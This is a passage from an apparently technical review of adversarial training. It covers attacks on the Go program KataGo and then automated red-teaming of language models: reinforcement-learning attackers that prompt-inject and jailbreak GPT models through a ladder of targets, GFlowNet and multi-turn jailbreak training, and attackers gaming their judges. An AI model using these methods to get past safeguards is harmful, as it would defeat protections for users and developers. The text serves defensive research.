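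Raising the defender's visit count too early could stall the attacker's training. The gift attacker's schedule moved from 128 to 256 visits before the attacker was ready. Its win rate fell and it made little progress until the researchers went back to 128, after which it recovered with no apparent lasting harm. A worse case came in the fourth of the nine rounds. The attacker had been training against a half-finished version of the defender, and when it moved to the finished defender at 64 visits, it won 3% of games and did not improve. More practice on the half-finished version raised this only to 5%. Restarting against the finished defender at four visits solved the problem. Tseng and colleagues think they could have skipped the half-finished version and saved 420 GPU-days.

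The gift attacker also learned to exploit the training setup. Training games on a full-size board were limited to 900 moves, and a game that reached the limit was scored as the board then stood. The attacker began dragging games out to the limit with long ko fights, in which the players keep retaking a single stone. This could have let it win from positions it would have lost if play had continued. The researchers changed the scoring so that reaching the limit counted as a loss, and the share of games reaching it fell from 59% to 22%. The stalling stopped when they set the penalty for reaching the limit at 1.6 points in the training score, above the maximum of 1.35 for an ordinary loss.

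### Nine alternating rounds

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced Wu's hand-made positions with full games against a live attacker. Defender 0 was the KataGo network of June 2022, and attacker 0 was the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the researchers trained the defender against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new defender, keeping the opponent fixed each time. Each side resumed training from its previous version.

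The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and 82% against itself, to maintain its general playing strength. The defender learned from its own moves, and a self-play game contains twice as many of them, so self-play supplied about 90% of the data. In preliminary tests, the defender often became weaker at ordinary play when self-play supplied 80% or less of the data, and it improved more slowly against the attacker when self-play supplied 95% or more.

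KataGo trains on a sample from a window of recent games. The defender's window was large enough to hold the games from every earlier defence round. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but they think it helped the defender retain what it had learned from old attacks. The attacker had a smaller window and trained for longer, so each round pushed all the previous round's data out of the window.

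| Round | Defender's training (GPU-days) | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Highest visits the attacker trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The attackers took 18 times as much computing as the defenders. A defender begins each round as a superhuman player and only has to learn to counter one fixed attack. In the first round, its win rate levelled off after 14 of the 61 GPU-days. The attacker begins by losing, and has to find an attack that works and then make it work against deeper and deeper search. Those games eventually used up the computing budget. From the fifth round to the eighth, the attackers never trained against more than 64 visits, and Tseng and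 colleagues doubt whether the next defender learned much from playing such weak attackers. The defenders were therefore tested less thoroughly than the number of rounds suggests.

When every attacker played every defender, a defender with 16 or more visits could usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. An attacker could usually beat its own defender and the earlier ones. The results did not form the kind of cycle that is possible in the invented table of two attacks and two defences. With a single visit the defenders remained vulnerable, and even with more search they rarely won every game against an attacker they had trained on.

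Attackers 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their own defenders, but attacker 9 beats all of the defenders, even at 4,096 visits. The researchers conclude that attackers 5, 6 and 8 had probably got stuck on poor versions of the attack. Testing each defender only against its own attacker therefore makes those three defenders look unusually strong.

Attacker 9 was not used to train any defender. It won 59% of games against defender 9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. But it descended from attackers that defender 9 had trained against, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two new ones outside the sequence. The first was close to a fresh attacker, because it started from an early save of the original attacker, from before that attacker learned the cyclic attack, and never trained against defenders 1 to 8. With just under 5% of defender 9's training compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only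 4% at 4,096. The second started from the finished original attacker and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

The near-fresh attacker rediscovered the cyclic attack in a new form. It gets KataGo to build a ring containing bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two parallel pairs of stones with a one-point-wide gap between them. It is normally hard to cut, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the defender can connect the pairs by playing on the other. The attacker surrounds the ring and threatens to cut a joint. KataGo makes the usual connecting move, and the attacker captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the attacker's many exposed stones nearby.

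This attacker won 13% of games against defender 9 at 512 visits even without searching, so extra search doesn't account for these wins.

The nine rounds gave the defender very little protection at low visits. The near-fresh attacker passed a 60% win rate against defender 9 at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network. The defender did become harder to attack at high visits, since neither of the two new attackers got far at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker's skill had spread quickly to higher visit counts. However, the original attacker also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly improving, so the new attackers may only need more training. Attacker 9's results show that a working attack existed at high visits.

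### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other Go programs that had lost to cyclic attacks probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might learn to judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails when the group forms a large ring. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, with no cyclic positions added. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

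The original cyclic attacker, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand, and found it easier to attack than the repaired KataGo networks. The transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11 by 11 board, where seeing the whole position should be easy. Convolution is evidently not the cause, though the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

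Training this attacker took more than four times as much computing as training its target, the transformer, counting everything the attacker inherited from the original. The additional training alone took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer.

### Three measures of robustness

Go has no obvious equivalent of the limit on pixel changes, so Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness.

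A program is human-robust if it never loses in a way that an ordinarily skilled person would have avoided. In the hypothetical test for this, an observer who knows everything about the game asks such a person to make a few of the program's decisions. The program isn't human-robust if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately turn the loss into a win. All the defended versions fail this test because amateurs can stop these attacks almost every time.

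Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest attacker that wins often enough. For a defender $D$ with a fixed amount of computing per move,

$$R_p(D) = \min\{\, C(A) : A \text{ beats } D \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games} \,\}$$

where $C(A)$ is the computing needed to train attacker $A$, which may use no more computing per move than $D$. As with accuracy under attack, an experiment can only set an upper limit. The near-fresh attacker's 81% shows that, for defender 9 at 512 visits, $R_{0.19}$ is at most about 1,400 GPU-days. For $p = 0.5$ there is a limit that needs no experiment, since anyone could repeat the defender's own training and win half the games against the copy.

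A win rate around 50% is therefore remarkable only if the attacker needed little training compute or is otherwise a weak player. The undefended KataGo network of June 2022 beats defender 9 in 66% of games when both use 4,096 visits, a higher win rate than attacker 9's. But attacker 9 was trained with 26% of defender 9's compute, and its strategy would fail against a competent person.

These percentages also depend on what counts as the defender's training. The total for defender 9 is about 28,300 GPU-days, of which nearly 21,700 went into KataGo before the nine rounds began. Most of the rest went into training the attackers it practised on. The near-fresh attacker used about a twentieth as much compute as the total, but about a fifth as much as the roughly 6,600 GPU-days that the defence added.

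The third definition, inference-compute robustness, is the rate at which extra search improves the defender's results against an attacker. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search a program needs to beat a copy of itself whose search is fixed. The defended programs needed more extra search than this to beat the strongest attackers. They did fairly well against the gift and bamboo-joint attackers, because a few thousand visits stopped most of the losses.

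### Why the repairs did not generalise

All nine attackers in the alternating rounds used cyclic attacks, and they differed mostly in the group inside the ring. Attacker 2 made this group very large, and attackers 4 to 6 made it small. Attackers 7 and 8 built it around kos, and attacker 9 eventually settled on a compact diamond. A person who knows how to beat one of these attackers would almost certainly beat them all, but the defenders seem to have learned each variant more or less separately.

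Self-play probably explains part of this. A program that trains only against itself seldom encounters these rings, because neither side has a reason to set one up, so it learns to judge whether groups are safe almost entirely from non-cyclic shapes. The attackers also add little variety. Once an attacker finds a variant that wins, its training doesn't reward finding another, so each round adds roughly one new kind of example. Rings can differ in size, in the shape of the inner group, and in how many empty points each group has next to it, and these features combine in a huge number of ways.

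Even so, Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, because defending against any one fixed attack took so little compute. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. The main obstacle is the compute needed to find the attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest relaxed or latent adversarial training, which can let an attacker disturb the network's internal signals directly instead of finding real moves that mislead it. They also mention training against a population of opponents, and defences that keep updating while someone is trying to find an exploit. They tested none of these, and nine rounds with one attacker at a time give little evidence of whether the collection would ever be large enough.

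### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network that lost to the big-ring attacker was already being replaced. KataGo's public update log records a larger, slower type of network that month. Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because their software would have needed extra work. New program versions followed in 2025, and outside contributors supplied stronger networks in March and April 2026. The log's entries cover strength, speed and training data, with no reference to cyclic attacks.

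In summer 2026 KataGo also released networks based on transformers. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a KataGo user that sells computer analysis of Go games, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights in ordinary games. The 2024 transformer also played well in ordinary games but still lost to cyclic attacks, although it was a much smaller project. Another group's hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers, which Tseng and colleagues discuss, did better than a purely convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions but still got some wrong. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a new attacker against any of KataGo's newer networks.

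## How attackers are trained against a strong defender

Tseng and colleagues could start training their Go attackers against a weak version of KataGo by lowering its visit count, which limits how much it searches before each move. Commercial language models have no setting that weakens them as effectively. An untrained attacker may fail in every attempt against one of these models, and reinforcement learning can't improve an attacker from failures alone.

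### When every attempt fails

Several of the attackers below learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, or by a variant of it. The attacking model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares them with one another. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and then compute its advantage:

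$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + c}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma$ is the spread of its rewards (their standard deviation), and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the attacker more likely to write the same text again, and a negative one makes it less likely. Groups of eight attempts give these values:

| Successes out of eight | Mean | Spread | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
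|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker has no successful text to learn from. If one attempt succeeds, training pushes the attacker strongly towards that text and slightly away from each of the other seven. The advantages are also zero when all eight succeed, but by then the attacker has little left to learn about that task.

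If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$, a group of $K$ attempts contains both outcomes with probability

$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K$$

Yin and colleagues call such a group informative. With eight attempts per group and a 1% chance that each attempt succeeds, about one group in 13 is informative. At a 0.01% chance, about one group in 1,250 is informative, so the attacker needs about 10,000 queries to the target for each informative group.

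Some training methods make better use of rare successes. PISmith, an earlier method by three of the same researchers, gives them extra weight and rewards the attacker for varying its output when it is doing badly. According to Yin and colleagues, PISmith succeeded in 95% of attempts against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on a prompt-injection test where plain GRPO managed 11%. But the extra weight has no effect when the advantage is zero. When Yin and colleagues used PISmith directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, two more robust OpenAI models, its success rate stayed at 0%.

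### A ladder of targets

Yin and colleagues kept the training method, the tasks and the attacker the same, and changed only the target. The attacker, an open model with four billion parameters, first trained against a model it could sometimes fool. It then continued training from the resulting weights against a more robust model.

The researchers choose each new target by freezing the attacker and testing it on the training tasks against the candidates. If the attacker has any success against the final target, they choose that one. Otherwise, they choose the most robust candidate against which it has any success. The procedure stops if the attacker fails against every candidate.

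They tested this on AgentDyn, which has 560 prompt-injection cases in simulated shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. The attacker trained only on the GitHub cases and could see only whether an injection had worked. The table gives results on all 560 cases, with ten attempts at each.

| Targets in training | Target in test | Successful attempts | Cases with a success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
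| Luna only | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Ordering the targets from weak to strong was not enough. An attacker trained against GPT-4o-mini did well against that model, but Luna blocked nearly all of its attacks. RL-Hammer, an earlier method that trains against a weak model and the final target at the same time, also failed, scoring 0% against both Luna and Terra. Its training rewarded attacks that worked on the weak model but not on the strong one.

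The table gives one figure for each ladder, with no measure of variation between repeated runs, and the longer ladders also involve more training. Neither run-to-run variation nor the extra training is likely to explain the gap between 1.6% and 45.0%. Lowering the target's reasoning effort would probably not have created a useful easier step, because the finished attacker broke 48.4% of cases with Terra on low effort and 43.6% on high.

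The sequence of targets may extend to GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family, though Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train against it. The attacker trained against Terra broke 16.7% of Sol's GitHub cases within ten attempts, enough for Sol to qualify as the next target. The same attacker broke 35.5% of cases on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, compared with 0.2% for the untrained attacker, and further training against that model raised its share to 82.3%.

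### A target that changes

An attacker that succeeds easily has a different problem. It tends to find one kind of attack that works and repeat it, which researchers call mode collapse. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, show an attacker that kept asking, in slightly different words, how to find a private person's home address. Its training method, a generative flow network or GFlowNet, is meant to produce variety. It trains the attacker to write each prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to

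$$p_0(x)\, e^{\bar{r}(x)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0(x)$ is the original language model's probability of writing the prompt. The average reward $\bar{r}(x)$ measures how harmful a classifier rates the defender's replies, from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how much this reward counts. This rule in principle covers every kind of successful attack, but in practice training finds the easy ones first and then explores little else.

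Yun and colleagues deal with this by changing the defender. Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker trains for a fixed period, and prompts that draw sufficiently harmful replies go into a permanent collection.
2. The defender writes a refusal to each collected prompt, under an instruction to refuse, and the researchers fine-tune it on these pairs.
3. The researchers return the attacker to its original weights and clear its memory of recent attempts, but keep the collection.

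This pushes the attacker towards new attacks because a prompt loses the extra weight from its reward once the defender refuses it. If $\beta$ were 0.1 in the formula, a prompt with the full reward of 1 would get about 22,000 times as much weight as it would with no reward. After five rounds, the researchers train a final attacker on the whole collection and use 1,024 of its prompts to fine-tune the defender. Attacks from every round therefore contribute to the finished defender, so their order matters less.

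The paper's abstract describes an improvement in attack success "from 0.07% to 31.28%", but the two figures come from different attacks on different defenders. Attacks from the changing-target method succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender fine-tuned on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks. The ordinary GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a defender fine-tuned with the changing-target method. This is good evidence that the changing-target method's collection of attacks covers much of the ordinary GFlowNet's collection and adds to it.

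Across four small open models, defenders fine-tuned with the new method blocked 99.7% of attacks from all the methods compared. Defenders fine-tuned on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks blocked 91.0%, and the original models blocked 39.6%. None of these attacks came from a fresh attacker, so the 99.7% is weak evidence of how well the defenders would block one. The extra fine-tuning added 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of about 22 and a half hours. The attacks became more varied over the first five rounds, after which their variety levelled off.

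Restarting the attacker is the opposite of what the target ladder does. It works here because the defenders are small models that initially let through about 60% of the attacks, so a new attacker soon finds one that succeeds. Against a model like Terra, a restarted attacker would probably earn no reward again. Continuing from old weights may make attacks less varied. In the nine Go rounds, each attacker started from its predecessor, and all nine used cyclic attacks.

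### From one message to a conversation

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the target fixed and makes the attacker's task harder in stages. Its method, AdvGRPO, first trains an attacker to write a single message that gets GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to help with a harmful request. The attacker makes eight attempts at each request. AdvGRPO then continues training from the resulting weights on conversations of up to three exchanges.

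In a conversation, the attacker sees each reply before it writes the next message. Every message is a separate training example with its own reward, so a message that draws a refusal scores low even if a later message succeeds. The conversation ends early once a reply scores above 0.9.

GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge. It marks each reply from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the harmful request, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. The reward is

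$$\frac{\text{fit}\times(\text{harm}+\text{detail})}{200}$$

With marks of 8, 6 and 4, the reward is 0.4. If the fit is 0, as with a plain refusal, the reward is 0 regardless of the other marks. The judge also scores the attacker's message in a similar way, on whether it stays with the goal, follows its assigned strategy and makes sense. This second score lets the attacker learn even when every attack fails. Training normalises the two scores separately before combining them, because a score that varies little would otherwise have almost no influence.

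One attacker, the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B, almost never succeeded at first because it tended to recognise the task as harmful and censor itself. The researchers added a third score for reasoning that stayed on the task, and the model began to improve after about ten training steps. The next table shows success rates against GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to five exchanges. The test requests come from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that the attackers did not train on.

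| Attacker | Format | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single message | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Conversation | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Single message | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Conversation | 60.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Single message | 0.5% | 71.0% |

A separate classifier not used in training judged these results, so the gains don't come merely from fitting GPT-4.1's judgments. But the results don't isolate the benefit of the stages, because the untrained 14B model already went from 33% to 60% just by having a conversation. SEMA, a rival method that plans all its messages before seeing any reply, reached 84.5% on the same requests and did slightly better than AdvGRPO on requests like those used in training.

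The direct test of the attacker's first, single-message stage measured its effect on the later joint training of attacker and defender. Without this stage, attacks from one outside collection succeeded against the resulting defender in 32.1% of cases on average, compared with 21.8% with it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the standard deviation without the stage was 16.9 points over three runs.

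Starting from a model with its refusals removed did not solve the problem. One such version of Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 55.0% of conversations, slightly less often than the ordinary version, possibly because removing refusals does not make a model more skilled at attacking.

### Rewards for variety

Researchers had tried to reward variety directly before they began changing the target. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, first had a language model produce thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. The attacker then made a series of attempts at each goal. After the first attempt, each new attack $p_T$ earned a variety reward based on its closest match among the earlier ones:

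$$R_{\text{variety}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \text{sim}(p_t, p_T)$$

The similarity measure compares numerical representations of the texts. In one version, the researchers removed the part of the representation that reflected the goal, so that the attacker had to vary its style. They multiplied the reward for variety by the other rewards, including the one for success. With invented values for these two rewards, a repeated attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for variety gets 0.09, while a more varied attack that scores 0.6 for each gets 0.36.

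The attackers were models about the size of GPT-3.5, trained against GPT-4 Turbo. The jailbreak results are averages over ten attempts per goal. Higher numbers in the last two columns mean more variety.

| Method | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Earlier "curiosity" reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
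| Varied goals, single attempts in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals and a variety reward | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals and a style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Plain reinforcement learning produced an attacker that almost always succeeded but wrote nearly the same text each time. The new rewards restored much of the lost variety but lowered the success rate by 7 to 17 percentage points. The curiosity reward was less reliable, and its success rate had a standard deviation of 42 points over three training runs.

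The measure of variety is questionable. Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their better variety score. Yun and colleagues found that prompts could score as varied on this kind of measure and still concentrate on a few categories of harm, so they also measured how widely the prompts were spread across the categories.

In a later paper, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained an attacker to pursue goals described in ordinary language. Without a reward for variety, its successful attacks were on average slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Adding the reward sometimes made the attacks more varied and the attacker better at new goals, but it also made training less stable, and some runs produced very poor attackers.

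### Rising attack strength in image training

Defenders can also fail to learn when they start training against opponents that are too strong. Curriculum adversarial training (Cai et al., 2018) and friendly adversarial training (Zhang et al., 2020) both strengthen the attacks as an image classifier learns.

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, show why a network's initial weights matter in adversarial training. They trained networks to read handwritten digits while an attacker changed each pixel by up to a fixed limit on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training from random weights stopped working at limits above about 0.35, and changing the network design, optimiser or learning rate made little difference.

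Training worked better when it started from a network already trained against weaker attacks. The researchers took a network trained at a limit of 0.3 and gave it five more passes over the data at 0.4, after which it read 90% of attacked digits correctly at the new limit. Raising the limit from zero by 0.01 on each pass worked about as well, with 91%. Starting from a network trained only on ordinary images did not help.

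The approach was less successful on CIFAR-10. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 on the 0–255 scale gave 32% accuracy under attack at 16, compared with 18% for a network that stayed at 8, but reduced accuracy on untouched pictures from 87% to 75%. Jumping from 8 to 32 reduced accuracy on untouched pictures to 33% and gave 16% accuracy under attack at 32, when random guessing would give 10%. Raising the limit gradually produced poor or overfitted networks.

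If an attacker can change each pixel of a digit image by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, they can turn every image the same mid-grey, so no network can do better than guessing. Yet a network trained at that limit, from a warm start, seemed to read 80% of attacked digits correctly. When Shaeiri and colleagues attacked it with more, smaller steps, accuracy fell to 30%. An attack that used the gradient's size as well as its direction reduced accuracy to between 14% and 20%.

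The network had learned to resist the particular attack used in training, as Kurakin and colleagues' network had with its one-step attack. Training with smaller steps largely removed the false result, lowering the apparent accuracy from 80% to 30%. The network trained at 0.4 withstood the stronger attacks. A schedule that raises the limit on the attacker's changes therefore also needs an attack search that can find the most damaging changes.

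### How a curriculum goes wrong

An attacker that moves to a harder target too soon again has no successes to learn from. Yin and colleagues tested an attacker trained against GPT-5-nano on Terra before training it there, making ten attempts at each of 180 GitHub cases, and all 1,800 attempts failed. An attacker that had also trained against Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. Its successes fell in 11 of the 180 cases (6.1%), whereas independent attempts at the same rate would have succeeded at least once in about 17.5% of cases, but they were enough for training to start.

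A test like this can miss very rare successes. If the true success rate were one in 600, a run of 1,800 independent attempts would still contain no successes about 5% of the time. But a rate that low would give the attacker very few successes to learn from in training, and the test takes much less compute than a full training stage.

Mode collapse can persist even when training encourages random variation. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a narrow set of framings for its requests, and tried two ways to make its wording less predictable. A bonus for unpredictability, similar to PISmith's, raised a measure of variety in meaning from 0.30 to 0.34 but cut the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A larger bonus made the output incoherent. The other method, which rebalances the training updates, left success at 83.8% and variety at 0.30. Reading the attacks confirmed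 that both attackers still relied on narrow strategies. The researchers think the reward for variety has to apply to strategies, because different wording can carry the same underlying attack.

Attackers can also learn to satisfy the judge without achieving the intended goal. Beutel and colleagues rewarded their jailbreak attacker equally for getting a harmful reply, as scored by a general classifier, and for achieving the specific goal it was given. The attacker mostly learned to raise the general score. Its success rates were 79% to 89% when any harmful reply counted. When the reply had to meet the specific goal, the single-attempt version succeeded 15% of the time and the versions trained on series of attempts succeeded 3% of the time. In their prompt-injection experiment, where only the specific goal counted, the trained attackers succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts.

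Narrow automatic tests seem especially easy to exploit. When Padmakumar and colleagues rewarded an attacker using a program that detected one kind of bad output, the attacks were simpler and exploited the detector more. They found little of this when they used many goals, each with its own written criteria for a language-model judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to add fixed checks to their judge, including one for an attacker that answered the harmful request itself instead of getting the defender to answer it.

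An attacker can also become too specialised in its training tasks or its target. Padmakumar and colleagues raised attack success from 33.9% to 85% on the goals used in training, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on new ones. Success on the training goals was highest after three passes over the training data, while success on some new goals peaked earlier. Yin and colleagues' final attacker broke 58.3% of Terra's cases on GitHub, where it had trained, but 31.7% on shopping. On AgentDojo, where it had not trained, it broke 29.9%.

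The GPT-4o-mini step probably failed because the attacker specialised in a weak target. It succeeded often against GPT-4o-mini but learned little that worked on Luna. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attacker against GPT-4.1 because they found that attacks learned against a relatively strong model were more effective and worked better on models the attacker had not encountered before.

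## What retraining the defender fixes and what it leaves open

A successful attacker produces inputs that make the defender fail, and developers can retrain the defender on them. Retraining usually makes the defender much better at handling those inputs, but it tends to help less against the next attacker and can undo earlier fixes.

### One update, step by step

An update usually has five steps:

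1. The developers collect attacks that worked. They may also keep attempts that failed.
2. They give each attack the right response. For a jailbreak this is a refusal. For a prompt injection it is usually to ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task.
3. They mix the attacks with ordinary training data.
4. They fine-tune the defender on the mixture, which means training it further from its current weights.
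5. They test the new version on the old attacks, on new attacks and on ordinary work.

The mixture gives the training objective

$$J(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\,L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacks}}\,L(\theta, x', y')$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of attack data, $x'$ is an attack and $y'$ is the right response to it. Unlike the min-max objective, this one contains no search for the worst case. The attacks stay as they were when the developers collected them, so a low loss shows only that the defender handles that collection. Developers can also add attacks during a larger training run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, according to *GPT-Red* (2026).

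Testing on new attacks is the hardest step, because it needs an attacker that has adjusted to the new version. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate small attacker against each version of a model, defended and undefended, to test whether a defence covers more than the patterns in its own training data. A failed attack at this step can mean that the attacker is weak, not that the defence is strong. PISmith, the adaptive attack that made no progress in most of the *RAISED* tests, also failed when used directly against GPT-5.6-Luna, a model that Yin and colleagues' ladder-trained attacker often beat.

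### How much attack data, and how large a step

Too much attack data can weaken ordinary performance, as it often did in preliminary tests with KataGo, and too little slows the repair. The right share depends on the task. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested one mixture on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. They replaced about 17% of an ordinary training set of 943,000 examples with examples that people had written to fool earlier models. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on one test set of such attacks, from 24.8% to 42.4% on a second and from 31.1% to 40.5% on a third. Accuracy on the two ordinary test sets changed by no more than a tenth of a percentage point.

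The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far each training step moves the weights. For a small step, the loss on any other group of inputs $g$, such as older attacks or harmless requests, changes by about

$$\Delta L_g \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_g\cdot\nabla J$$

Each of the two gradients points in the direction that increases its loss fastest. The repair also helps group $g$ if these directions broadly agree, but makes the defender worse on $g$ if they conflict. A higher learning rate speeds up both the repair and any damage. Adding examples from group $g$ to the mixture changes the direction of the step, which a lower learning rate can't do.

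In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) trained a language model with a small learning rate, which they raised gradually to 0.00002 over the first tenth of training. They stopped training early based on results on held-out examples. They used the same settings throughout, so their experiment doesn't show what a faster or slower update would have done.

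### Forgetting earlier repairs

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when developers drop earlier attacks from training. They first trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against an attack that limits the total size of the change to an image. They then introduced three more attacks one at a time, fine-tuning for ten passes over the data after each. One bends the image slightly, one changes each pixel by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, and one shifts the colours.

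The table shows accuracy when each update used only the newest attack. The attacks are recomputed on the current network.

| After training on | Untouched images | Total-size attack | Bending attack | Per-pixel attack | Colour attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-size attack | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| Bending attack | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| Per-pixel attack | 88.0% | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
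| Colour attack | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% |

The bending repair raised accuracy under the bending attack by 52 points, but two later updates removed almost all of that gain. The per-pixel repair shows both signs of the formula above, since it restored protection against the total-size attack but destroyed most of the protection against bending. A developer who tested the final network only on untouched images and colour attacks would have found no problem.

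Replaying old attacks prevents much of the loss. One method picks a single attack for each batch of images, choosing more often those that currently cause the most errors. A more expensive one computes every known attack on every image and trains on the worst. Dai and colleagues also added a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's scores. They based this on a bound for the difference between the losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ under two attacks, where $L_1$ is the larger:

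$$L_1 - L_2 \;\le\; M\,(\bar d_1 + \bar d_2) + D$$

Here $\bar d_1$ and $\bar d_2$ are the greatest distances that each attack can move the scores, averaged over the images. $M$ limits how fast the loss changes as the scores move, and $D$ accounts for the finite sample of images. If neither attack can move the scores far, protection against one can't be much worse than protection against the other. The bound does not establish that this protection is good. The penalty acts only on the attacks used in training, so it helps against other attacks only if the network's scores become steadier in general.

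The next table compares the methods after all four attacks. An image counts towards the middle column only if the network labels it correctly under each attack.

| Method | Untouched images | Correct under all four attacks | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.4% | 2.5% | 16.1 hours |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 90.5% | 19.2% | 27.9 hours |
| Replay by error rate | 86.6% | 29.4% | 15.7 hours |
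| Replay by error rate, with penalty | 87.6% | 34.9% | 26.9 hours |
| Worst known attack | 83.6% | 36.0% | 26.8 hours |
| Worst attack, all four from the start | 84.3% | 37.4% | 61.1 hours |

Replay without the penalty took slightly less time than training on only the newest attack and protected the network far better, so a developer has little reason to discard old attacks. The case for adding the penalty is less clear. Dai and colleagues describe the extra training time as small, but that applies to the updates. The penalty also doubled the initial training time, so replay with the penalty takes about as long in total as worst-attack training. It is 4 points more accurate than worst-attack training on untouched images and about 1 point less accurate under attack. Each update takes around three hours instead of four to eight and a half, which matters if an attack is already in use. On two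 other image collections, training on all the attacks from the start gave better results than updating in stages.

The penalty also helped against attacks that the network had not trained on. Adding it to the initial training against total-size attacks raised accuracy under bending from 2.1% to 48.2%. In a separate experiment with a weaker penalty and twelve kinds of attack, the share of images that the network labelled correctly under all twelve rose only from 0.1% to 5.9%.

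### Refusing harmless requests

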